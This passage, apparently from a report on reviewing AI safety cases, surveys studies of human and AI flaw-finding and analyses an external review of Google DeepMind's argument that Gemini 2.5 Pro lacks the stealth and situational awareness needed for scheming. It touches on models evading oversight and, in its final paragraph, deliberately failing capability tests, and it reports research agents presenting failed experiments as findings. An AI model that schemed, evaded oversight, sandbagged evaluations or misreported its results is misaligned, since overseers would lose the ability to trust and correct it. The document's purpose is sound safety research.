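Baron admired the study but raised other doubts about how Kuhn scored the answers. She did not count a description of how a cause might work as genuine evidence, because it only elaborates the theory. Baron replied that a mechanism can bear on whether a theory is true. Most scientists, he said, were not worried about irradiated food or bovine growth hormone because there was no plausible mechanism for either to do harm. He also defended people who answered with an alternative theory when Kuhn asked for evidence against their own. In a criminal trial, for example, a plausible account in which someone else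 committed the crime can be a powerful argument for the defence.

A more serious problem with applying Kuhn's results to reviewers is that she mostly asked people to attack their own theories. Mercier and Sperber point to later studies in which people attacked somebody else's. In one, Kuhn and colleagues asked mock jurors to reach a verdict and then presented them with a different one, and nearly all found counterarguments to it. In another, by Shaw, every participant quickly found counterarguments to a claim that was not their own. Finding a counterargument falls far short of finding a claim's decisive flaw, but these studies show that people in Kuhn's earlier work struggled partly because the theories were their own.

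Kuhn found that people reasoned no better about subjects they knew well. Teachers reasoned no better about school failure than about the other topics, and parole officers no better about crime. This is weak evidence about expert reviewers of safety cases, because Kuhn interviewed only five teachers and five parole officers. She also scored the form of an answer, such as whether it counted as a counterargument, and not whether it was true or important. An expert could therefore score the same as a layperson while knowing far more about what goes wrong in schools.

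Long practice seems to help. In *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents’ Thinking* (2011), Kuhn and Crowell had young adolescents debate social issues with each other electronically over several years. The adolescents afterwards wrote better arguments on new topics than comparison groups did.

### Planted errors in medical papers

The closest well-known test of expert reviewers comes from medical journals. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted, added eight weaknesses in its design, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports found an average of two of the eight. Only 10% found four or more, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking them to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they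 found.

Ten years later, Sara Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers spot errors, and found that it had only a slight effect. They randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. They sent each reviewer three papers, with nine major and five minor errors added to each. On the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. On the next two, they found averages of 2.71 and 3.0.

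These results distinguish giving the right verdict from finding the flaws more clearly than the logic problems do. The error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, meaning that the trial had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Rejection was the right verdict, so a substantial minority of the reviewers who judged correctly missed even the error that was easiest to find. They may have rejected the paper because of other planted errors, or for unrelated reasons.

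How much extra reviewers help depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer finds 30% of the errors on average. If all the errors are equally hard to find and the reviewers work independently, three reviewers will together find $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. But if each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each error in one half and no chance of finding any in the other half, the average is still 30%, but three reviewers will find only about 47%, and no number of reviewers will find more than 50%. In Schroter's study, biased randomisation was much easier to find than the average error, so the second assumption is closer to the truth, though too extreme.

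### Fallacies and defeaters in safety cases

Safety engineers have tried to help reviewers by listing the mistakes to look for. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, drawn partly from real safety cases. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, adopt its 18 types and illustrate them with small drones. The types fall into three groups:

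- Relevance fallacies use material that doesn't support the claim. For example, "use the newest-looking battery" is bad advice because a battery's appearance tells you nothing about its health.
- Acceptability fallacies rest on premises that nobody should accept as they stand. "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly" is circular.
- Sufficiency fallacies provide too little evidence. An engineer might conclude that a battery will last for an eight-minute flight because of how much charge it used in two one-minute flights.

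Reviewers can use a list like this to name common errors, but they still have to judge how weak the argument is. In an example from Gohar and colleagues, designers call a drone safe because it has flown 100 times without trouble. The paper labels this a gambler's fallacy because past success does not guarantee future safety. That is true, but 100 successful flights are still evidence. If the flights were independent and typical of future use, the calculation used for the 50 failed tests would put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the chance of trouble per flight. The argument is far too weak for an airliner, but might be adequate for a cheap drone over an empty field.

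Mercier and Sperber also argue that many so-called fallacies in ordinary arguments come in degrees. In their example, a slippery-slope argument is reasonable to the extent that the first step makes the later ones likely. A reviewer who rejects every argument that matches a type on the list will raise many false alarms. This matters especially for AI because every inability argument resembles what the taxonomy calls arguing from ignorance, but its strength depends on how hard people looked for the capability.

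Gohar and colleagues wanted a broader classification covering every kind of defeater. They searched papers published from 2004 to 2024 and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. After adding their own team's arguments about drones, they had only six safety arguments from ten papers. They sorted the defeaters in these arguments into seven categories, including logical fallacies, mistaken assumptions about how people will use the system, and problems with the validity of the evidence.

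The small sample may reflect what companies publish more than how carefully they work, since engineers could have considered many defeaters and left them out of the published version. Either way, outsiders have few worked examples from which to learn what a good objection to a safety case looks like or how the developers answered it.

Even so, some of the examples would help an AI reviewer. One defeater is that the tests used to set a drone's maximum safe wind speed did not include turbulent winds. The invented 50-test case has the same flaw, and a reviewer who went through the list asking "which conditions of real use are missing from the tests?" could well think of the missing tools. But Gohar and colleagues warn that a taxonomy built from existing literature may reinforce familiar patterns and leave out new risks.

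It is an open question whether such lists make reviewers better at finding flaws. *Safety Cases*, which Habli, Alexander and Hawkins wrote before their work on AI, found very little evidence on whether safety case methods work. It notes that engineers have devised detailed procedures for reviewing safety cases, but the main study of their effectiveness relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. Accounts of big projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

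Habli and colleagues say evidence is lacking because few safety cases are public, companies can't share their data, control studies are missing and funding is scarce. A company is also unlikely to pay for a safety programme twice so that researchers can compare two methods. An experiment on reviewers would face much smaller obstacles, because researchers could plant flaws in one safety case, give copies to two groups and give only one group the fallacy list. The *BMJ* researchers used essentially this design.

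### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known flawed safety case to pass an independent check is that of the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

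In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws that led to the fire. He thought a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. He also found that QinetiQ had agreed to sign off BAE's work without reading or otherwise checking its reports.

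The accident is enough to show that independent assessment doesn't guarantee a sound safety case, but it can't show how often assessment fails. Public inquiries don't examine the safety cases of aircraft that haven't crashed, so nobody knows how many flawed cases passed without consequence, or how many flaws other assessors caught in time. Haddon-Cave also knew where the fire had started, which made the hazard much easier to recognise than it would have been in 2004.

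The Nimrod case is also weak evidence about people's ability to find flaws, because an adviser who signs off a report without reading it doesn't show us how many errors they would have found by reading it carefully. The *BMJ* reviewers who returned reviews but missed most of the errors are better evidence. The two failures also need different remedies, because an adviser who hasn't read the document needs clearer duties and more time, while a careful reader who misses errors may need different expertise.

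### Which results carry over to AI safety cases

The medical trials are the most relevant because they tested experts on long technical documents without telling them how many errors to expect. Reviewers of AI safety cases probably miss many serious flaws too, but not necessarily 70% of them. A journal reviewer typically spends a few hours on a paper, whereas a safety reviewer may have weeks, can question the developer and can sometimes run tests. However, the planted errors were of kinds that medical researchers had understood for decades, and safety reviewers have much less past experience to draw on. Safety reviewers are likely to do better than the *BMJ* figures on statistical mistakes visible in the document, but could easily do worse on hazards that the developer never mentioned.

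The finding that people are stricter with other people's arguments than with their own probably applies to experts too, since they also want their work to succeed. But having someone else review an argument could help only a little if that reviewer already agrees with the conclusion. OpenAI's procedure assigns a member of another team to look for flaws. This separates the reviewer from the author, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer doubts the release is safe. A reviewer who strongly expects AI to be dangerous may instead accept a weak argument against the release.

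Kuhn's low success rates probably don't apply to professional reviewers, whose job is to attack other people's claims. Her finding that confidence was unrelated to the quality of people's evidence is more likely to apply, because a reviewer who misses a flaw rarely finds out. If a safety reviewer approves a flawed case and the model never causes harm, the reviewer gets the same feedback as if the case had been sound.

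There is least evidence on whether good critics can also produce better arguments. The *BMJ* trials scored the errors that reviewers found, not whether they could design a better study, and Trouche and colleagues had participants choose between two existing answers. Groups discussing the Wason task did produce new solutions, but that puzzle has a single right answer. Only Selden and Selden's study comes close to comparing how well the same people judge a given argument and construct a correct one, and it had eight participants.

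## Do AI models judge arguments better than they make or criticise them?

Researchers can have one AI system write an answer, judge it and criticise it, thousands of times over, and compare how well it does each. This comparison is mostly missing for people. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison, made at OpenAI with language models that are now long out of date.

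The models' main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text. In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king, who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting mentions only a medieval kingdom. *Generating* means writing that summary. *Discriminating* means giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether it has a flaw. *Critiquing* means finding the flaw and naming it, in this case that the summary leaves out the video game.

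### The gaps between the three abilities

A summary, a yes or no and a written criticism have no common unit. Saunders and colleagues got round this by using each ability to choose an answer, and then measuring how good the chosen answers were:

- For generating (G), they took a single answer from the model.
- For discriminating (D), they took two answers and kept the one that the model rated less likely to be flawed.
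- For critiquing (C), they had the model criticise both answers, asked a person how severe each valid criticism was, and kept the answer that came off better.

Each gap is then one quantity minus another. For example, D − C is how much more a model's yes-or-no judgements improve its answers than its written criticisms do.

One of their measures is a win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats one of the model's answers picked at random, with a tie counting as half a win. G is 50% by definition. With two answers to choose from, the random pick is the chosen answer itself half the time, so a perfect judge scores

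$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 75\%.$$

Suppose a model selects the better answer 80% of the time using its yes-or-no judgements and 60% of the time using its criticisms. Then D is 65%, C is 55%, and the gap is 10 percentage points.

On the summaries, discriminating worked best, followed by critiquing and then taking a single answer. The models could apparently detect flaws that they did not describe. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but the gap between discriminating and critiquing stayed about the same.

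Saunders and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation for part of that gap. A discriminator might mark a summary down because it matches the writing style of a particular person whose summaries often had flaws, without detecting any flaw in the summary itself.

The gap also changed direction between tasks. Discriminating beat critiquing on a logic puzzle as well, but critiquing did better on adding six-digit numbers and on a reading-comprehension test. The scoring somewhat favours critiquing, because a model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in, and the checker discards it if it is wrong. For addition, the checker was a program that knew the right digit. For the summaries, it was a person, and people comparing two answers agreed only about 75% of the time.

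Saunders and colleagues also had models rewrite their summaries, which is close to producing an alternative. Small models improved their summaries little or not at all. Large models improved theirs whether or not they first received a criticism, and criticisms gave an advantage only when the researchers selected the best of several. Generating eight rewrites without criticism and keeping the best worked at least as well. So the large models didn't need to name a flaw to improve these short summaries.

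### The generative AI paradox

The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a system is better at checking answers than at producing them. One measure of this gap is the difference between D and G, which Saunders and colleagues found was usually positive. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, seems to find the opposite. Its hypothesis is that models learn to produce expert-looking work without acquiring the understanding a person would need.

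Write $g$ for how well someone generates answers to a task $t$, and $u$ for how well they understand such answers. The hypothesis is that if a person and a model generate equally well, the person understands better by more than some margin $\epsilon$:

$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon.$$

The researchers tested models' understanding by asking them to pick the right answer from a list and to answer questions about text they had written themselves. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote better answers than people but was worse than people at picking them. Both models showed this pattern on 7 of the datasets. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a document when the alternatives were off-topic, but did so only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

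The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Saunders and colleagues compare a model's judging with its own writing, while the paradox study compares a model with a person. Suppose a model writes an acceptable summary 80% of the time. If it writes two, both are acceptable in 64% of cases and exactly one is acceptable in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If it picks the right one in 70% of the cases where only one is acceptable, the summary it keeps is acceptable 64% + 0.7 × 32%, or about 86%, of the time. This is above 80%, so its generation-verification gap is positive. A person who writes equally well but picks correctly 95% of the time reaches about 94%. A model can therefore be better at checking than at writing and still check less accurately than a person who writes equally well.

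The scoring also widened the gap between the results. Many different summaries can be acceptable, and crowd workers judged whether the models' writing succeeded. When asked which answers they preferred, they often chose GPT-4's over human ones for their length and elegant style. In the picking test, only one option counted as right, and the researchers had designed some of the wrong ones to mislead. Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, had their models choose between two ordinary drafts.

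A safety case that reaches a reviewer is more like the misleading options, because its authors have already removed the mistakes they could see. The remaining flaws are therefore likely to be subtle.

### Rating critiques of conceptual arguments

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer tests come closer to what a safety reviewer does. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, decision theory, ethics, politics and other subjects. Most of the arguments address questions of the kind Carlsmith calls conceptual. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1, overall and on criteria such as how central the point it attacks is to the argument and how well the attack succeeds.

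One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral obligation from plain facts. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0.05 or less, since the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if she were wrong. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, which makes her moral beliefs true along with all the others. The same experts rated this critique 0.95 or more.

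Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rated the bad critique at 0.9. Both critiques correctly conclude that the argument fails. The model would therefore have passed a test that scored only verdicts, although it had accepted the wrong explanation of the flaw.

To compare models, Cooper and colleagues looked at pairs of critiques of the same argument. A model that ranks a pair in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's two ratings, so it loses 0.02 for confusing a 0.45 with a 0.43, and 0.8 for confusing a 0.9 with a 0.1. These are some of the average penalties:

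| Judge | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |

Random guessing gets half the pairs wrong, so GPT-5's penalty is equivalent to getting about 23% wrong, with clear-cut pairs counting most. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Opus 4.1 went from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the benefit doesn't carry over.

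The experts agreed with each other more than GPT-5 agreed with them. On a second measure, the average difference between two sets of ratings, Oesterheld differed from Cooper by 0.139 and GPT-5 differed from Cooper by 0.208. Even GPT-5's score may overstate its ability to judge arguments, because a model could do fairly well by recognising who wrote each critique. Most of the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are strong, while critiques by models are disproportionately weak.

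Newer models do better. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 follow-up on the same dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 had an average penalty of 0.050 in a small test. The smaller open model Qwen 3.6-27B had 0.100. These figures come from a different selection of critiques, so they are only roughly comparable with those in the table.

The follow-up also looked at critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before extra training, Qwen scored 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. Part of this difference is probably because Cooper and colleagues deliberately included in the dataset some model-written critiques that AI judges had overrated. The result is still a warning for any company that would use one model to write objections to a safety case and another to decide which of them people should read. After training on a few hundred expert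 ratings, Qwen no longer gave any of these critiques such a high score, and it closed about half the gap to Opus. Such a large gain from so little data suggests that Qwen already had the ability and that ordinary prompting had failed to bring it out.

According to Epoch AI, the dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The dataset's makers put the ceiling at about 85 because the experts don't fully agree.

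Rating someone else's critique is easier to test than writing one. Drucker and Mahowald tested how well AI models write objections and repairs, using definitions of 20 concepts. One copy of a model looked for counterexamples to a proposed definition, another repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid, so some of the repairs presumably fixed problems that didn't exist.

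Smaller models are not strong at judging arguments either. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests on argumentation, found room for improvement in every skill, especially reasoning and assessing the quality of arguments. One of the models, Mistral-22b, leaned towards positive or high ratings on almost every task.

### Breaking the reasoning of research papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran the most careful test of flaw finding in long documents. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, they planted flaws in papers that leading AI and language-processing conferences had accepted. They treat a paper as a hierarchy in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a finding. A paper is sound only if all these connections hold, so its structure is very similar to that of a safety case.

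A language model, GPT-4o-mini, extracted this structure from each paper, broke one connection, and then changed the text to match. There were three kinds of edit:

| Edited part | Original | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A speech model beats text-only baselines and earlier speech methods | It beats all existing models |
| Conclusion | A training method raises accuracy on a maths test by 5% | It also brings a 7% improvement, which the experiments never produced |
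| Result | ChatGPT's consistency score is 0.907 | The score is 0.807, and the paper draws the same conclusion |

Reviews by AI models vary even when nothing important has changed, so Dycke and Gurevych also made harmless edits. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, swapped American and British spelling, added small language errors, and rearranged the layout. From 133 papers they produced 391 damaged versions and 540 harmless ones.

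They then compared the review of each altered version with the review of the original. A reviewer that notices broken reasoning should, on average, comment more on soundness, make a smaller share of positive statements and give a lower score. The researchers tested 12 automatic reviewers. Most were general models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and Phi-4) given either a simple prompt or a conference's reviewing guidelines. The others were TreeReviewer, a system of several cooperating agents, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, two models trained specially for reviewing.

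None of the 12 responded significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless edits, on any of the three measures. Dycke and Gurevych divided the difference between the two responses by the ordinary variation between reviews of harmless versions. The highest value was 0.126, for Reviewer2, and GPT-4.1 with the simple prompt reached 0.078.

To check that their measures worked, they built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score. Its value was 1.70. But this reviewer paraphrased a single existing review each time, so its reviews had much less random variation than real ones. The check shows that the measures can detect a reviewer that always notices the flaw, but they could miss a real reviewer that noticed one flaw in twenty. With more than 900 altered papers, an average shift of a fifth of the ordinary variation should probably have shown up.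 So the reviewers may have caught a few of the flaws, but they can't have caught many and reacted strongly.

The planted flaws were also imperfect. Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample and judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about which ones. Some edits did little more than insert the word "significant", and a busy human reviewer might have ignored those too.

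Dycke and Gurevych conclude that automatic reviewers clearly lack the ability to check research logic. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they asked for general reviews and never told the models to check whether each conclusion followed from the results. A model that misses a faulty inference when reviewing a whole paper might find it if asked about it directly. Earlier researchers reported that GPT-4o-mini found about 40% of errors in papers. Dycke and Gurevych think it could do so because many of those errors, such as a mistake in a well-known formula, only required it to remember the right version.

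This matters for safety cases because the flaw in the invented 50-test case is an overstated finding. A model could know every standard formula and still review that case favourably.

### Research graded by the people who knew the question best

The models that Dycke and Gurevych tested are now out of date, and more recent evidence is more favourable to AI reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied production and criticism together in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget. One author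 from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents completed nearly all the engineering without help, and the authors thought the agents' starting hypotheses resembled their own. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak experiments, and then presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

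Each agent could also send its draft to a second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. On Nguyen's point, for example, it wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The earlier automatic reviewers had missed overstated findings of this kind.

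The agents could not turn these criticisms into better research. They mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, and left the weak experiments unchanged. Narrowing the claim in the 50-test case would help just as little. Kirgis and colleagues add that the AI reviews listed the most serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When an outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts while the other reviewers were much more negative, both agents gave the lenient review too much weight.

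Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI research has a generator-verifier gap, meaning that models judge research better than they produce it. They explain that their experiment can't establish this because both papers under review deserved rejection, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have been right each time. The overlap in specific criticisms is better evidence, since a reviewer can't name the right flaw merely by being negative. But the AI reviews were long, and a long list of complaints will include some of the right ones.

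The human grades have weaknesses too, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. This probably didn't change the outcome, since the agents' failures were so severe. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same problems. Still, the study covered only two research questions, and neither was about safety.

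### Tests without an answer key

All these studies needed a standard for correct answers. The addition study used a computer program, and the study of altered papers used a record of the flaws the researchers had introduced. The dataset of critiques relied on expert ratings, and Kirgis and colleagues relied on people who had spent months on the same question. Nobody has an equivalent standard for the verdict on a real safety case, because nobody knows for certain whether the release is safe enough.

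Without an answer key, it is hard to tell a discerning AI reviewer from a merely harsh one, or to train a better one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that many tasks in managing AI risk provide no feedback from experience, so models have to rely on the kind of argument used in philosophy. Progress on mathematics and code is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would review a safety case.

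Safety cases also depend on more than their text. Dycke and Gurevych chose flaws that a reader could find without outside knowledge, and the critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected are often short enough for an expert to rate in 5 to 15 minutes. A safety case reviewer may have to read test logs and think of a hazard that is missing from the document. None of these experiments tested whether a model would notice such an omission.

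An answer key for individual objections may be more feasible than one for verdicts. Four to six experts independently rated the same 52 critiques in the dataset, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. However, the raters were a small group who mostly worked on the dataset together, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that others might have agreed less.

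## What did outsiders find in Google DeepMind's scheming safety case?

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They made an inability argument, which is that the model would lack the skills to cause severe harm even if it had aims its developers did not intend. Six outsiders reviewed the case and published their findings in April 2026. There is no known correct answer to check their verdict against, but they recorded the doubts they had on a first reading and what they added over the following weeks.

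### The argument

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the first half of the argument, which is that a model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in. The second half of the argument is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

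Write $H$ for "the model can cause severe harm", $S$ for "it has enough stealth" and $A$ for "it has enough situational awareness". Then the argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

This is valid, so if the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false too.

DeepMind cites expert consensus to support its claim that scheming requires situational awareness. To support its claim that scheming requires stealth, it compares AI with human employees. It argues that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm and that the company will oversee AI at least as closely, so an AI would have to be as good at concealment as the best humans to cause such harm.

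The second half rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one of the eleven, the model can finish its task only if it notices that a setting limits how much it can write at a time and changes that setting. DeepMind takes poor results on such tests as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### How the reviewers worked

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the review took about four person-months. Each of the six reviewers worked roughly one day a week for three months. Together they had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, but some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the team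 worked from published documents.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases. Its goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, co-wrote the method's manifesto, so the team was not a neutral judge of how well it works.

After studying the method, the reviewers read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. Two of them each checked the logic of one branch of the argument, then criticised the other's work. The team also modelled the system, developed four ways it could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases.

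The system model has eleven components, including the AI model, the people who assign and review work, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools and the monitors. DeepMind's tests left out much of what would surround the AI model in real use, which is the same kind of gap as the missing tools in the invented 50-test case. The reviewers slightly overstate this gap when they say the tests cover only the AI model, since they also describe the tests as running it as an agent on a Linux system.

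The logic check produced a list of 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted half of them in its own paper. Sorting the list by the part of the argument that each defeater attacks gives the following counts:

| Part of the argument | Already noted by DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The top-level claim and what severe harm requires | 5 | 7 |
| What the tests show about the model | 5 | 3 |

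DeepMind seems to have known the weaknesses of its tests fairly well, and the outsiders contributed more on the assumptions behind those tests. The numbers are small, though, and some entries overlap. One defeater the reviewers list as their own is that DeepMind chose a pass mark arbitrarily, but elsewhere they quote DeepMind calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

DeepMind had already noted ten of the defeaters, so the reviewers' contribution there was to insist that it answer them. DeepMind called these defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future anyway. The reviewers object that it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

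### Severe harm and the two counterexamples

The safety case doesn't define "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not test a claim without a threshold, so they chose one, drawing on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale. They count a single incident as severe if it causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

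They then looked for counterexamples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and put forward two:

- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. It sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

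Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold, so it is not a counterexample by their definition. CrowdStrike's is large enough, but DeepMind could reply that an outage costing a few billion dollars did not significantly harm humanity. Whether the premise holds depends on the definition that DeepMind left out, so that omission is a more important finding than either example.

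Both incidents were also accidents, in which nobody was trying to hide anything. They show that ordinary checks can miss a disastrous change, but not how often such checks would miss a deliberate one. The reviewers are suitably cautious, saying that the examples cast doubt on the premise. They briefly mention a better example in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on positions that one of its traders had concealed. The concealment was deliberate and the loss far exceeded the reviewers' threshold, although one could argue about how skilled the concealment was.

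The reviewers also checked whether the premises had the support DeepMind claimed. The diagram of the argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for the premise about human oversight, but the paper has only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies. For the expert consensus on situational awareness, DeepMind cites two works. One of them, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways alignment can fail without situational awareness. The safety case leaves these out, an omission that a reviewer could find only by reading the cited paper.

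### Two versions of the conclusion

The claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The claim in the text is mostly limited to severe harm through scheming, and in the abstract it is only that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm. The reviewers described how an employee's mistake, such as giving a model far too much access, could lead to severe harm even if the model had neither stealth nor situational awareness. If they are right, the diagram's claim is false, but the claim about scheming could still be true, because an accident of this kind isn't scheming. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that it intended the broader claim because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind.

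They also argue that a model might do severe harm with only one of the two abilities, and recommend that DeepMind show that its model lacks both. In the notation above, they replace the first premise with a weaker one:

$$H \Rightarrow (S \vee A), \qquad \neg S \wedge \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

This version is also valid, and it requires more evidence about the model. But the weaker premise is still false if an employee's mistake can lead to severe harm when the model has neither ability. The change could therefore fix the argument for the narrow claim about scheming but, by the reviewers' own analysis, not for the broad claim.

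### How much the tests show

To weigh DeepMind's evidence $E$ for a claim $C$, the reviewers asked how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

Suppose a model without situational awareness fails a certain test 90% of the time, and a model with it still fails 60% of the time because it lacks persistence or uses tools poorly. One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks situational awareness by $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$. Failing eleven independent tests of this kind would multiply the odds by $1.5^{11}$, or about 86.

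However, nine of DeepMind's eleven tests are variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests, which makes the factor $1.5^3$, or about 3.4. This is probably their best criticism, because it is specific to this case, anyone can confirm it from the test descriptions, and DeepMind could fix it by writing more varied tests.

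These numbers are invented. The reviewers decided against publishing any, because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap. They gave ratings in words instead:

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
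| Current models do not reliably show the behaviour that the awareness tests measure | Moderate |
| Current models lack the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

A weak rating means the tests do little to support the claim, not that the claim is probably false. The two reviewers who produced the ratings found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence, but said its outputs were "not directly useful".

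The reviewers give DeepMind little credit for needing only one of its two inability claims to be true. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of lacking stealth and the same chance of lacking situational awareness. The chance that it lacks at least one is $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%, if the two are independent, but only 80% if both claims are false in exactly the same circumstances. A single cause could make both claims false, since a model that recognised the tests might fail both sets on purpose.

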